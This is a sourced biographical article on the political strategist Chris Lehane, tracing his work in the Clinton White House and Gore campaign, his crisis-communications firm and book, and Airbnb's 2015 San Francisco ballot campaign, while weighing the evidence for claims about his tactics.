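# Chris Lehane: a career from the Clinton White House to OpenAI

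## The Clinton White House and the Gore campaign, 1992 to 2000

Chris Lehane (born 1967) is an American lawyer and Democratic political strategist. He joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2024, and as its chief global affairs officer he leads its policy work and its dealings with governments. His earlier career matters to AI policy because, as Lapowsky reports in *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, people who have worked with or against him think the company's harder line towards opponents resembles his own tactics. He learned most of those tactics in the 1990s, working for Bill Clinton and then for Al Gore.

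Lehane went to high school in Kennebunk, Maine. He graduated from Amherst College in 1990 and from Harvard Law School in 1994, according to the Computer History Museum's *Christopher Lehane*, a biography from about 2012. The Bangor Daily News' *Mainer a general in Clark's camp*, a profile from early 2004, traces his start in politics to congressional campaigns in Maine and his "big break" to the 1990 campaign of Joseph Brennan, a former governor. In 1992, while still a law student, he worked in Maine for Clinton's presidential campaign. The newspaper says he raised money, while other biographical accounts say he was the campaign's political director in the state. Either job was a modest post in a state with four electoral votes. Three years later, he was working in the White House.

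### The scandal unit

His new employer was the White House Counsel's Office, whose lawyers advise on the president's powers, vet nominees, teach staff the ethics rules and oversee White House contacts with the Justice Department. *The White House Counsel* (Borrelli, Hult and colleagues, 2024) stresses that their client is the office of the presidency, not the person who holds it. Scandals fit badly into this routine because they take up the time of everyone involved, and several administrations have handed them to a separate staff, as Ronald Reagan's did for the Iran-contra affair. Leon Panetta, Clinton's chief of staff, explained that the White House can then say that named people are handling the crisis, and "it doesn't tie up the rest of the operation."

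Whitewater was an Arkansas land venture in which Bill and Hillary Clinton had invested years before he became president. In March 1992, as FindLaw recounts, The New York Times linked the couple to the venture and to Madison Guaranty, a failed savings and loan association. By January 1994 Clinton was so tired of the questions that he told his attorney general to appoint a special prosecutor, hoping to end them, but they multiplied. Kenneth Starr took over the inquiry later that year, and investigators in Congress and elsewhere also examined the suicide in July 1993 of Vince Foster, the deputy White House counsel, and the firing in May 1993 of the White House travel office staff. In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress, which gave them the power to issue subpoenas.

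Until then, the people running the White House also handled Whitewater. Jane Sherburne, the lawyer who led the new unit, explained the change in *Jane Sherburne*, an August 2000 interview with the television journalist Chris Bury. She and Harold Ickes, the deputy chief of staff, wanted the press secretary who briefed reporters every day to stop speaking about Whitewater. They also wanted the staff who sought votes in Congress for the president's bills to stop dealing with congressional investigators. Sherburne, assessing an arrangement she had helped design, thought it worked well for a while. Reporters stopped asking Mike McCurry, the press secretary, about Whitewater and took their questions to Mark Fabiani, a lawyer and former deputy mayor of Los Angeles whom Ickes had recruited from the housing department in 1995.

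Lehane was Fabiani's junior partner. According to the Computer History Museum, he was Special Assistant Counsel to the President from 1995 to 1997. *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* lists Fabiani as Special Associate Counsel. During Lehane's years in the job, Senator Alfonse D'Amato held hearings on Whitewater, the House investigated the travel office, and Hillary Clinton testified before a grand jury in Starr's investigation.

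The Counsel's Office scandal unit of 1995 to 1997 did not handle the case of Monica Lewinsky, the former White House intern whose relationship with Clinton led to his impeachment. Lapowsky credits Lehane with working to discredit the president's investigators at the height of that scandal. Press calls about the story began on 21 January 1998, according to a University of Rochester profile of a White House aide who took them, and Lehane had left the office by then. He served at some point as counselor to Andrew Cuomo, who became housing secretary in 1997, and he became Vice President Gore's press secretary during 1998. Lapowsky's claim is therefore doubtful as an account of Lehane's time in the Counsel's Office, though he may well have defended Clinton while working for Gore.

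### How Fabiani and Lehane worked

They practised crisis communications, which means managing what the public and press learn about a person or organisation during a scandal or emergency. The fullest account of how they did it is the Washington Examiner's *Absolutely Fabiani*, a profile that Matthew Rees wrote in mid-2000 for The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine. When Fabiani arrived, the White House routinely withheld documents. He argued for releasing them, saying that the appearance of a cover-up did more damage than the facts of any one case. Hillary Clinton was among those who wondered why they should volunteer embarrassing information about themselves.

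But Fabiani timed these disclosures to limit their impact. He released embarrassing documents on Friday evenings before holiday weekends, when few people follow the news. He also gave reporters unflattering material that congressional Republicans were bound to publish anyway, so the White House could call it old news when they did.

The method came under strain in January 1996. In December 1995, Sherburne's lawyers had found a memo in which David Watkins, a former White House aide, blamed Hillary Clinton for the travel office firings. Investigators had subpoenaed such papers long before. The White House sent the memo to the House committee on 3 January and to Starr the next day. By Rees's account, Fabiani was the first to give it to the Associated Press. On 4 January an assistant to the Clintons reported finding in the White House residence the billing records for Hillary Clinton's 1985 legal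 work for Madison Guaranty, which investigators had been seeking for years. Fabiani was again the first to share them with reporters.

Sherburne insisted to Bury that the billing records supported what the first lady had always said, but this made little difference. Starr called Hillary Clinton before the grand jury in person, and D'Amato's flagging hearings regained momentum. On the travel office, the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 104-849* found that the firings resulted from pressure by Hillary Clinton and Harry Thomason, a friend of the Clintons. Releasing bad news first works when it is done early, but these papers were already years late. Being able to choose which reporter saw them did not help Fabiani explain away the delay.

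A smaller episode from the same month went better. Hillary Clinton told a radio interviewer that her side had shown The New York Times all of the Whitewater documents. That was untrue, and the newspaper was preparing to report it. Before the story ran, the White House staff established the facts and got her to say publicly that she had been mistaken. As Sherburne remembered it, this softened the coverage.

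The other half of the method was to attack the investigators. Fabiani told reporters that D'Amato's hearings were a partisan show, since the senator was backing Bob Dole for president, and pointed to D'Amato's own ethical troubles. He then prompted the first stories about Starr's alleged conflicts of interest. But he refused to join a campaign against a Washington Post reporter who covered the scandals, although Hillary Clinton favoured it.

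Rees credits Fabiani and Lehane with turning coverage from hostile to neutral or even non-existent, and a reporter for the conservative Washington Times told Rees that Fabiani had never misled him. Nearly all the praise is for Fabiani, however, and Lehane's own part in these episodes is hard to make out. According to his biography, he fielded questions from investigative reporters and helped coordinate the administration's responses during the 1996 campaign. The only work that can be attributed to him by name is a memo.

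### The memo on "conspiracy commerce"

"The Communication Stream of Conspiracy Commerce" is usually described as a 332-page report, but only about two and a half pages are original text. The rest is mostly press clippings, with some Internet printouts and papers from Democratic National Committee research staff. The memo is undated, but the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1997) places it in July or August 1995. McCurry said that one of Fabiani's junior staffers, who was familiar with the Internet, had put it together. In 1997, Parry's *Clinton Scandals* identified that staffer as Lehane. ABC News' *Clinton White House's Conspiracy Theory of Right-Wing Conspiracy Theories* (2014), published when the Clinton library put the memo online, calls him only its reported author.

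The office had noticed that reporters' questions were tracking rumours on the Internet, then a new thing for a press office to worry about. When a reporter rang about one, the staff could hand over the packet and show where the story had been. The memo sets out the route in stages:

1. Wealthy conservatives and think tanks pay for newsletters and newspapers such as The American Spectator and the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review, which print a story.
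2. The story spreads on the Internet.
3. British tabloids pick it up, and right-of-centre American newspapers take it from them. Sometimes those newspapers take it straight from the Internet.
4. A congressional committee looks into it.
5. The rest of the American press can now report it as a "real" story, because Congress is investigating.

The memo's best example concerns Foster's death. An Arkansas state trooper said a White House staffer had called to tell him about it hours before the park police informed the White House, which would have meant officials were hiding something. According to Parry, the London Sunday Telegraph ran the claim first. Two organisations funded by Richard Mellon Scaife, an heir to the Mellon fortune, repeated it. It then appeared on the Internet and later in The Washington Times and the New York Post, and D'Amato's committee took it up. The staffer swore she had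 made the call later, the documents supported her, and the committee's investigators could not substantiate the trooper's account.

So the mechanism was real in at least one case. Lehane did not invent the idea. James Carville, Clinton's campaign strategist, had talked publicly about a "media food chain" in April 1994. Lehane added the documentation and a lurid tone. Scaife did pay for some of the operation. ABC News cites a 1999 Washington Post report that he gave The American Spectator $2.3 million to look for damaging stories about Clinton. But the memo makes the much bigger claim that he directed the whole operation, casting him as a "Wizard of Oz" figure.

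When the memo became news in January 1997, the press ridiculed it. NPR's Barbara Bradley (1997) spoke of "widespread incredulity", and a Weekly Standard editor called it paranoia at the highest level of government. McCurry pointed out that the story of the memo had itself gone from a Wall Street Journal column to The Washington Times to his briefing room, as the memo predicted. Reporters asked him about Newsweek's recent suggestion that the White House used similar channels to discourage coverage, with Carville and friendly journalists steering colleagues away from Paula Jones's lawsuit against the president. McCurry said only that the White House had been aggressive in answering false attacks, and should be.

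A year later, in January 1998, Hillary Clinton blamed the Lewinsky story on a "vast right-wing conspiracy". Many accounts, including Lapowsky's, say that Lehane coined the phrase, but the evidence is thin. Lehane's memo used the phrase "right-wing conspiracy industry" to mean an industry that manufactures conspiracy theories, whereas she alleged an actual conspiracy against her husband. Coverage in 1997 conflated the two ideas, as when Bradley reported that the White House claimed evidence of a right-wing conspiracy to plant stories. The memo probably helped to spread the idea of such a conspiracy.

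### Press secretary to Gore

Lehane moved from the vice president's office to Gore's presidential campaign in 2000. Time's *The Kids In The Hall* calls him the campaign's press secretary, while Rees calls him its chief spokesman. Press secretary was his title, and chief spokesman describes his work; his own biography lists him as press secretary of the Gore-Lieberman campaign and "one of" its chief spokespeople. Fabiani, who joined in June 2000 as deputy campaign manager for communications, ranked above him.

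During the Gore campaign, opposition research became a prominent part of Lehane's work. This meant collecting damaging or useful facts about a political opponent, often to pass to reporters. When Lehane heard that Bill Bradley, Gore's rival for the Democratic nomination, was about to attack Gore over tobacco, he gave reporters Bradley's own voting record, which was much like Gore's. The record wasn't secret, but it was useful because Lehane released it as Bradley was preparing to attack.

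Kevin Mattson, a former director of the Maine Democratic Party who was supporting Bradley, told the Bangor Daily News that Lehane once asked to meet him privately at a party conference in Portland. Mattson went to the room and found Gore, who asked for his support. Mattson said he gave in.

Lehane and Fabiani also let Howard Kurtz, the Washington Post's media critic, follow their work on condition that he publish nothing until after the election. The Washington Examiner's *Gore’s "Room Service" for the Press* (2001), a mocking Weekly Standard item, retells the best of what Kurtz saw. To upstage George W. Bush's plan for prescription drugs, Lehane took Gore's book-length document on the subject to a New York Times reporter's hotel door, calling "Room service." He pressed so hard for front-page coverage that her editor shouted at him over the phone to leave her alone. He drove another Times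 reporter to an office to watch, in slow motion, a Bush advertisement in which the word "RATS" flashed by, and later berated him for writing about Gore's loose way with the truth. The favours evidently had little effect, as the Times did not give Lehane the front-page coverage he sought and the second reporter wrote what he wanted.

The election came down to Florida, where Bush led by a few hundred votes and Gore sought hand recounts. Katherine Harris, the Republican secretary of state, had to certify the result, and Lehane called her a "hack" and a "lackey". According to Kurtz, Gore had quietly encouraged the attack before telling his staff to avoid inflammatory language. Fabiani had attacked D'Amato and Starr in much the same way, by focusing attention on their partiality. The attack on Harris did not change the outcome. The Supreme Court stopped the recount in December, and Bush won the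 state by 537 votes.

### The drink-driving story

Five days before the 2000 election, a television station in Maine correctly reported that police had arrested Bush for drink-driving in Kennebunkport in 1976. Karl Rove, Bush's chief strategist, accused Lehane of being responsible for the disclosure in a memoir published in 2010, according to Mediaite's *Karl Rove’s New Memoir Exposes Leak Of Bush DUI Arrest*. Lehane had denied it at the time, telling reporters, "We had absolutely nothing to do with this," according to The Independent. Gore's campaign chairman also denied it.

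Suspicion fell on Lehane largely because he came from Kennebunk, the town next to Kennebunkport. The Washington Examiner's *The Maine Event* (2000), another Weekly Standard item, noted his Maine upbringing that same week but acknowledged that nobody had proved a link to the campaign. The story is known to have reached the press through Tom Connolly, a Portland lawyer and Democratic convention delegate. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Dem activist OUI source; Lawyer Connolly unrepentant*, a police officer overheard Connolly talking about the arrest at the county courthouse and told a television reporter. Connolly then gave her the arrest record. He told the press that he had no connection with the Gore campaign, CBS News reported.

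This leaves open how Connolly learned of the arrest, and Rove's charge remains an allegation. Connolly could have learned of it without Gore's staff, because local reporters could find it too. *A Late-Breaking Campaign Skeleton* (Shepard, 2000) describes how one of them, Ted Cohen of the Portland Press Herald, discovered it in July, but his newspaper did not pursue the story.

Whether the story moved many votes is also uncertain. Bush had been ahead in Maine and level nationally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fox News has some GOP thumping in its past*, and he went on to lose Maine and several other states, some of them narrowly. Yet when Gallup (2000) asked 1,987 likely voters that weekend, 87 per cent said the arrest would have no effect on their vote and 9 per cent said it made them less likely to choose Bush. Many of the 9 per cent were Democrats who would not have voted for him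 anyway, but one independent in ten also said it made them less likely to, and the election was so close that a small fraction of those independents would have been enough to change the result. Rove said the campaign's biggest mistake was letting the story break so late, when Bush could have told it himself months earlier. Fabiani had advised the Clintons in 1995 to disclose damaging stories early themselves.

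## Crisis consulting and the book Masters of Disaster, 2001 to 2014

After Gore's defeat, Lehane and Fabiani founded Fabiani & Lehane in 2001, at first in Washington and later with offices in San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego. Lehane's biography at the Computer History Museum lists companies, trade groups, public bodies, candidates and individuals as clients, and describes the service as "strategic advice and tactical execution". In practice the partners worked out what a client should say, then arranged news stories, coalitions and advertisements to convey it. Lehane told the San Francisco Chronicle in 2002 that he liked "taking strategies and tactics we used in the White House and applying them" to companies. Calitics, a blog of left-wing California Democrats, later quoted the remark to criticize him.

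### Three clients

The firm's first well-known job led to an accusation of a conflict of interest. In April 2001, during California's electricity crisis, Southern California Edison, a utility in deep financial difficulty, hired the partners. On 21 May Governor Gray Davis, whose approval ratings had slumped, hired them too, for $30,000 a month of public money. Edison was then seeking help from Davis and the legislature. Bill Jones, a Republican who hoped to unseat Davis, asked the state's ethics commission to investigate. Lehane denied any conflict, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Davis Chided for Using Consultants*. He argued that the governor and Edison had already agreed that the state should buy the utility's transmission lines, and that the partners had been open about both jobs from the start.

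That was true, but Edison still stood to gain from decisions by Davis, whom Lehane was advising. An anti-tax activist sued, and the state controller held up the payments. In July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Davis' Energy Advisors Draw SEC Attention*, the partners settled by agreeing to stop working for Davis and to take no money for their work. No court ruled on whether there had been a conflict of interest.

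In 2004 Fabiani and Lehane worked for News Corp., Rupert Murdoch's media company, against Nielsen, which measures television audiences and was about to modernise its method. The Don't Count Us Out Coalition, made up mostly of Latino and African American advocacy groups, complained publicly that Nielsen would undercount minority viewers. News Corp. paid for the campaign, and Fabiani and Lehane ran it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Studios bring in PR doctors*. The groups may well have believed their complaints, but Lehane's 1995 memo had complained about rich men paying for stories that reached the public through other people, and he was now doing something similar for a broadcaster.

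The best record of the firm's work comes from the studios' dispute with the Writers Guild of America. The guild's members went on strike on 5 November 2007, and polls showed that the public sided with them. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, the studios' bargaining body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, hired Fabiani and Lehane, along with Steve Schmidt, who had run Arnold Schwarzenegger's 2006 campaign for governor. A full-page advertisement soon appeared in the Hollywood trade papers, offering writers a "new economic partnership". A person familiar with the plan told the Los Angeles Times that it was meant to split moderate writers from their leaders. When talks collapsed on 7 December, the alliance used the same phrase in its statement (AMPTP, 2007). It said the average working writer's salary under the offer would be more than $230,000 a year, and that the guild's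 negotiators had never concluded an agreement in the industry.

In the ABA Journal's *Writers Used YouTube To Drum Up Support*, Patric Verrone, the guild's president, admitted that members "felt panic" at the hiring. But the guild had plenty of idle comedy writers, who made videos for YouTube. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Private overtures led to strike breakthrough*, the breakthrough came through a private meeting on 10 January, when the head of the guild's negotiating committee went to the home of Peter Chernin, News Corp.'s president. The strike ended in February. There is little sign that the publicity campaign swayed the writers.

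It cost Lehane some of his other clients. Farsetta reported in *Unions to Lehane* that a Los Angeles local of the Service Employees International Union had fired him, and Change to Win, a federation of unions, also ended his contract. Andy Stern, the service employees' president, said Lehane's days were "numbered in the labor movement." But in 2010 Lehane helped launch Level the Playing Field, a union-backed group that attacked Meg Whitman, the Republican candidate for governor.

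Both partners worked on all three of these accounts, but each also had his own clients. The San Diego Reader describes Lehane as sometimes working with Fabiani and sometimes not. Fabiani had advised the San Diego Chargers football team since 2002, and in 2010 the cyclist Lance Armstrong hired him to deal with doping allegations. When the two men appeared on a San Francisco radio programme, KQED's *Masters of Disaster* (2012) listed Armstrong under Fabiani's name. Lehane's entry named Goldman Sachs, Gore's cable channel Current TV, Madonna, the National Hockey League and the film-maker Michael Moore. KQED described these as clients of Lehane's company, so the list is only a rough guide to who did the work.

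One job that critics attribute to Lehane alone is his defence of KFM, the consortium building a new span of San Francisco's Bay Bridge, after welders complained in 2004 that manganese fumes had made them ill. The blog Calitics accuses him of helping to cover this up and quotes him as telling The New York Times that KFM "always puts the safety of its workers and the public first". Calitics published the charge during the writers' strike, when it was campaigning for unions to drop him, and it documents only a spokesman's reassurances.

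### One master of disaster or two?

By then journalists rarely mentioned either man without the nickname "Masters of Disaster". Most credit Newsweek with inventing it. VanderMey (2014), in *A Fortune book spoiler*, dates it to a 1996 profile of the pair. She ties the name to their work for Clinton's presidential campaign, but their main job was in the Counsel's Office. Other writers tie it to the Lewinsky scandal, which broke in 1998, two years after that profile.

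The Weekly Standard called the title "self-proclaimed" in two articles, both now hosted by the Washington Examiner. The first, Rees's profile of June 2000, applied it to both men in the text but to Fabiani alone in the subheading, which called him "the Democratic Master of Disaster". The second, published the following January, was an item on Kurtz's account of the Gore campaign. So Newsweek may have coined the name or printed one that the partners were already using. They were certainly using it by 2012, when they put it on the cover of their book.

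### Clark against Dean

In 2003 Lehane was communications director for Senator John Kerry, who was seeking the Democratic presidential nomination and had fallen behind Howard Dean, a former governor of Vermont. Kerry's staff disagreed about how hard to criticize Dean, and in September Lehane resigned, as the Los Angeles Times' *Key Aide to Kerry Quits Campaign* reported. By 9 October he had joined Fabiani on the campaign of Wesley Clark, a retired general, according to *Lehane joins Clark campaign* (2003), a Daily Kos blog post whose writer called him "my favorite boogeyman".

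Joshua Green described what followed in "Playing Dirty", an article on opposition research in the June 2004 issue of The Atlantic. He told the public radio programme On the Media that Lehane was one of the "most feared and loathed" Democratic practitioners, and gave an example of the technique. While Dean was criticising President Bush over national security, reporters learned that a nuclear power plant in Vermont, Dean's own state, had received the lowest safety rating in the country. This would otherwise have been a minor local story, but its timing made Dean look like a hypocrite. Green thought that dozens of such stories, arriving in a "drip, drip, drip", had changed how the public saw Dean. Lehane had timed his release of Bill Bradley's tobacco votes in the same way in 2000.

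On 16 January 2004, three days before the Iowa caucuses, The New York Times ran a front-page profile of Lehane headlined "Master of the Political Dark Arts". The Bangor Daily News quotes the profile as calling him "frenetic, colorful and, some contend, devious". It is less clear how much of the material on Dean came from him. The American Spectator's *Uncivil Behavior* reported that several pundits suspected him because Kerry's campaign had sent researchers to Vermont early on and he would have known what they found. This shows that he had the opportunity to supply the material. The same article quotes an aide to another candidate who blamed former Clinton staff helping Clark's side.

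Dean finished third in Iowa, where Clark had not competed. Kerry won Iowa and later the nomination, while Clark won one state and withdrew in February. If the stories did cause Dean's defeat, they mainly helped Kerry, whose campaign Lehane had quit.

Green saw nothing improper in reporting the information, most of which was in the public record. He objected that readers were never told who had supplied a story, or that the supplier meant to hurt someone. He compared the practice to insider trading because the campaign and the reporter both benefit, and only the audience doesn't know about the arrangement.

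### The defence of California's climate law

Lehane also built a business in ballot measures, proposed laws that voters accept or reject directly, which are common in California. In 2007 he helped to defeat a Republican plan to change how the state divides its electoral votes. Early in 2009 he and Fabiani joined Schmidt and other strategists from both parties in a firm that worked only on ballot measures. Announcing the firm, Lehane said that the measures that succeed "have crossed party lines or have been seen as bipartisan". Calitics scoffed that he was going where he had always wanted to be, "safe in the arms of his Republican pals".

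The campaign against Proposition 23 in 2010 followed that formula. The measure would have suspended California's 2006 climate law until unemployment fell to 5.5 per cent and stayed there for a year. Unemployment was then about 12 per cent, so this meant suspending the law indefinitely. Supporters presented the measure as a way to save jobs. Opponents focused on its main funders, the Texas oil refiners Valero and Tesoro, and called it the "dirty energy proposition". Their co-chairs were a Republican, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state George Shultz, and a Democrat, the hedge fund manager Tom Steyer. The opponents raised roughly three times as much money as the supporters.

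Voters rejected the measure by about 62 per cent to 38. Climate One, a forum for talks on climate change, credits Lehane with leading the strategy, but the campaign also had so much money and such well-known chairmen that nobody can say how much of the margin was his doing. Lehane later became chief strategist of Steyer's NextGen Climate, according to KCRW's *Chris Lehane*. NextGen was a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

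### The ten commandments

In December 2012 Lehane and Fabiani published *Masters of Disaster: The Ten Commandments of Damage Control*, written with Bill Guttentag, a film director. An excerpt from the book in Throughline Group's *The Ten Commandments Of Damage Control* (2013) sets out the rules, nearly all of them with a warning attached:

1. Full Disclosure. Whatever can come out will come out, and a slow leak does most of the lasting harm. But you can apologise only once.
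2. Speak to Your Core Audience. Settle on a few points and repeat them at every chance, without pandering.
3. Don't Feed the Fire. Resist the urge to do something that makes matters worse. Playing too safe can also lose you the game.
4. Details Matter. Have precise answers ready, because a tiny discrepancy can become the story. You are not obliged to confess everything, though.
5. Hold Your Head High. What people do after a mistake often hurts them more than the mistake. Tell the whole story when you have the moment, as you won't get another.
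6. Be Straight about what you know, what you don't, and how you will fix the problem. People notice hedging. If you lack an answer, set up a way of finding it, and don't start a fight you can't win.
7. Respond with Overwhelming Force. Decide which groups matter most and what they need to hear, then keep saying it simply. Don't let the message tie your hands.
8. First In, First Out. Get your account out early and let somebody else become the star of the scandal. Know when to stop.
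9. No Swiftboating. Rivals will exploit your trouble, so expose their motives before they define you, and leave bystanders alone.
10. They Dissemble, You Destroy. If opponents misrepresent you, go after them hard, but only when you can prove it beyond doubt.

The ninth rule is named after the Swift Boat Veterans for Truth, who attacked Kerry's war record in 2004. VanderMey recounts that Kerry thought it beneath him to reply until his poll numbers had already fallen.

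Most of the book's advice rests on its opening premise that the facts are bound to come out, so a client can choose only who tells them and when. Holding them back adds days of coverage, and the concealment then becomes a story too. The phrase "drip, drip, drip" appears in both the book's first rule and Green's account of the attacks on Dean, and both refer to a steady supply of small damaging stories. Lehane's side tried to inflict this on opponents, so he had good reason to tell clients to publish everything at once.

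The book's premise that secrets come out is weaker than it looks, because nobody can study the ones that stay hidden. Polioptics, a site about political stagecraft, attributes the demand for Lehane to "scores of victorious skirmishes that never make the headlines". If that is right, much of the trouble clients paid him to handle never became public.

The book's model for holding your head high is Gavin Newsom, whose affair was reported in newspapers in 2007, when he was mayor of San Francisco. By VanderMey's summary, he told the press that everything they had read was true, apologised, and did not discuss it again. Confirming the reports left journalists with nothing to uncover, and his silence afterwards gave them nothing new to quote. The book particularly praises him because he "had the discipline to shut up." Newsom won re-election easily that November. VanderMey's example for the first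 rule is a contrasting case, Tiger Woods, who let rumours about his affairs build for days before he confessed.

But Newsom's was an easy case, because the facts were few and already public, so disclosure did him almost no further harm. He wasn't a neutral choice either, since he had called Fabiani "the best the Democrats have got" in 2004. Lehane had also campaigned against Whitman, the book's example of a candidate who had not prepared for detailed questions, two years before the book came out.

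### Disclosure and overwhelming force

"Respond with Overwhelming Force" means repeating a message and taking visible action; the last two rules cover attacking. VanderMey's examples include appointing a commission, starting an internal review or bringing in a respected expert, while every employee who deals with the public gives the same message. Someone who has told the whole truth can do all of this without contradicting themselves. Newsom used a single sentence as both his disclosure and his message.

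The two rules conflict when the facts are still missing. A company that responds in force on the first day may have to correct itself on the tenth, when it has already made its one apology. If it waits for a full review, it stays in the news. Under the sixth rule, it can avoid both problems by admitting what it doesn't know and promising to find out. Appointing a commission can be a way to find out or a respectable way to delay the answer, and the rules include no test for telling which.

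The harder conflict arises when the facts are known and very bad. Lehane and his co-authors cut one public company's ten-page press release to three sentences for its shareholders. They wrote that the company was "pleased to have put this matter behind it once and for all". The share price rose. The edit was excellent advice on message but had little to do with disclosure. Together with the reminder that a client is not in a confessional, it suggests that "full" disclosure means disclosing everything that would come out anyway. Fabiani had taken much the same approach in the White House to papers that Republicans were about to publish.

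Clients can also ignore the rule altogether. Armstrong denied doping for years, including while Fabiani was advising him, and confessed in January 2013, a month after the book came out. The timing was awkward for Fabiani because the book began by advising full disclosure, though he may not have known the truth.

Reviewers liked the book. Publishers Weekly praised its clear principles and expected it to be "the go-to manual for the foreseeable future". VanderMey called it smart and thought its advice on disclosure was correct but common. Publication Coach's *Mini review* recommended it as preparation but warned that no book would be enough once a disaster had begun. Jamie Court, president of Consumer Watchdog, called it the "perfect playbook" for anyone under fire, although his group had argued in 2001 that Davis should pay the two consultants out of his own pocket. Court thought there would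 be fewer scandals if companies followed the book.

Lehane and Guttentag also co-wrote a film, *Knife Fight*, which Guttentag directed. Rob Lowe plays a political fixer who rescues candidates from scandals, and Polioptics describes the script as drawn from Lehane's own riskier jobs. Lehane's biography describes the film's theme as using the "toughest means" for the noblest ends. The film earned less than $5,700 in cinemas.

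## Airbnb and the crypto industry, 2015 to 2024

Airbnb, a website for renting out rooms and homes for short stays, hired Lehane in August 2015. *Airbnb appoints former Clinton White House advisor to lead public policy* (Groden, 2015) reported the appointment. About ten weeks later, San Francisco, the company's home city, voted on a measure to restrict its business. Lehane had spent years on California ballot measures, and he ran Airbnb's dealings with governments much like an election campaign.

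### The legal problem

Airbnb grew by offering rentals that many cities' housing laws banned or were not written to cover. San Francisco did not pass an ordinance legalising rentals of less than 30 days until October 2014, when thousands of homes were already on the site. Only permanent residents who registered with the city could offer such rentals. They could rent out a home for up to 90 days a year while away and without limit while living there. The ordinance required Airbnb only to tell its users about the rules.

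The city could barely enforce this. According to Splinter's *Airbnb went to war with San Francisco and won*, it had four enforcement officers for up to 10,000 listings, of which 730 were registered, and Airbnb refused to hand over data on the other hosts. So the dispute was largely about who should answer for an illegal listing. The city would miss most illegal hosts if it had to track down each one. Fining Airbnb could make the company remove the listings itself, and it stood to lose much of its local business as a result. Airbnb also faced different rules in every city. Portland allowed short-term rentals only in owner-occupied homes, and Austin capped them at 3 per cent of the homes in an area.

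Housing advocates argued that landlords were turning homes into hotels. In May 2015, San Francisco's budget analyst estimated that Airbnb listings might have taken between 925 and 1,960 homes off the residential market, San Francisco Public Press reported. That was a tiny share of the city's housing but equal to 11 to 23 per cent of its vacant homes. Airbnb replied that renting out a room helped people afford to stay in an expensive city. It said over 90 per cent of its San Francisco hosts were sharing their main home, and that hosts earned $11,000 a year on average. Both sides could be right, since a minority of hosts with several properties can take up a lot of housing.

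### Proposition F

Share Better SF, a coalition of hotel workers' unions, tenant groups, neighbourhood groups and property owners, put Proposition F on the ballot for 3 November 2015. According to Ballotpedia's *City of San Francisco Initiative to Restrict Short-Term Rentals, Proposition F*, the measure would have capped short-term rentals at 75 days a year, whether or not the host was at home, and banned them in "in-law" units, the small secondary flats common in San Francisco houses. Hosts would have had to file quarterly reports. Anyone living within 100 feet of a rental could have sued the host or the website over violations. Airbnb would have had to take down illegal listings or face fines of up to $1,000 a day for each.

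The campaign against the measure began with a July poll in which 46 per cent of voters supported it and 44 per cent opposed it, according to *How Airbnb Became A Mobilizing Tool In A Tech-Powered Victory*, an account in Campaigns & Elections by Nicole Derse, whose firm was the lead consultant. She names Lehane as senior adviser. Most voters thought people had a right to share their homes and also thought the business needed rules, but many did not know that rules had just come into force. No single objection was strong enough to defeat the measure, so the consultants grouped several, including lawsuits between neighbours and the reports to the city, under the phrase "too extreme".

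The campaign also kept Airbnb out of the argument as far as it could. Its advertisements and speakers talked about middle-class hosts who used their rental income to repair a roof or care for a sick parent, and it found real hosts to tell those stories.

Ballot campaigns normally have to ring strangers to find supporters, but Airbnb already had contact details for more than 130,000 hosts and guests in San Francisco. It emailed, wrote to and phoned them, and showed them advertisements on its site. The hosts mattered most because they had income to lose. Organisers recruited some of them to lead in each of the city's 11 electoral districts, where they held house parties, spoke to reporters and signed up friends. About 2,000 small businesses publicly opposed the measure.

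Volunteers and paid staff then canvassed voters who did not use Airbnb. According to CNN Money (2015), Lehane told reporters that they had knocked on 285,000 doors and held 105,000 conversations; Derse's figures are slightly higher. The campaign also tried to change who voted. It made sure that UpVote, a new non-partisan group, had the money to register young people, who favoured Airbnb but seldom voted in local elections. In a separate operation in Cantonese and Mandarin, the campaign told Chinese-American voters, who owned a large share of the in-law units, that they would lose the right to rent them out.

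Voters rejected Proposition F by 111,348 to 88,945, or about 56 per cent to 44.

### Organising or money?

Opponents of the measure raised $9.0 million, nearly all of it from Airbnb, while supporters raised $1.1 million. San Francisco Public Press found that Airbnb spent $4.7 million on television airtime and supporters spent about $104,000.

Lehane emphasised the organising, saying that $5.6 million had gone on that and on communicating directly with hosts and guests. That figure is hard to reconcile with the city's data, because it and the television spending add up to more than the campaign raised. The timing of the swing also suggests that television had more effect than organising. The advertisements started in the last week of August, and by mid-September the campaign's own poll had it 16 points ahead, with about seven weeks of door-knocking still to come. Supporters of the measure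 ran no television advertisements that month. The final margin was 11 points.

Derse reports that 81 per cent of the hosts her team targeted voted, which is very high for a local election. But campaigns tend to contact people who are already likely to vote, so the organising probably caused only part of that turnout. Jason McDaniel, a political scientist at San Francisco State University, gave more weight to endorsements. The mayor, the local Democratic Party and Gavin Newsom, by then lieutenant governor, all opposed the measure, and the campaign spent its money making sure that voters knew it.

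Some of Airbnb's advertising was misleading. One advertisement showed a woman asleep and warned that the government would make residents report when they slept in their own beds. The measure would have required hosts to report how many days they occupied their homes each quarter, as the existing ordinance already did. The advertisements did not mention that Airbnb itself would face fines and lawsuits, and the company did not answer San Francisco Public Press's questions about them. The supporters' campaign was also weak. Its only television advertisement blamed Airbnb for thousands of evictions, a claim nobody had established. The firm that made Airbnb's advertisements had also made some in favor of the measure to test on focus groups. One of its executives thought that one of these would probably have won the vote for the supporters.

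Lehane described the measure's supporters as the hotel industry. Two hotel owners' associations gave $74,000, about 7 per cent of what the supporters raised. The hotel workers' union and its local branches gave $430,000, and Dale Carlson, who organised the campaign, said this money came from housekeepers and cooks who feared for their jobs. Hotel workers and owners shared an interest in the measure, but Lehane's description left out most of the people who supported it.

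### Making the campaign permanent

The morning after the vote, Lehane told reporters that Airbnb would help set up 100 home-sharing clubs around the world within a year. According to VentureBeat, each would get training, organising tools and an Airbnb employee to handle relations with the company. Lehane promised clubs "of the people, for the people, and by the people". The clubs would lobby for hosts and could take complaints to Airbnb, but they depended on the company for support.

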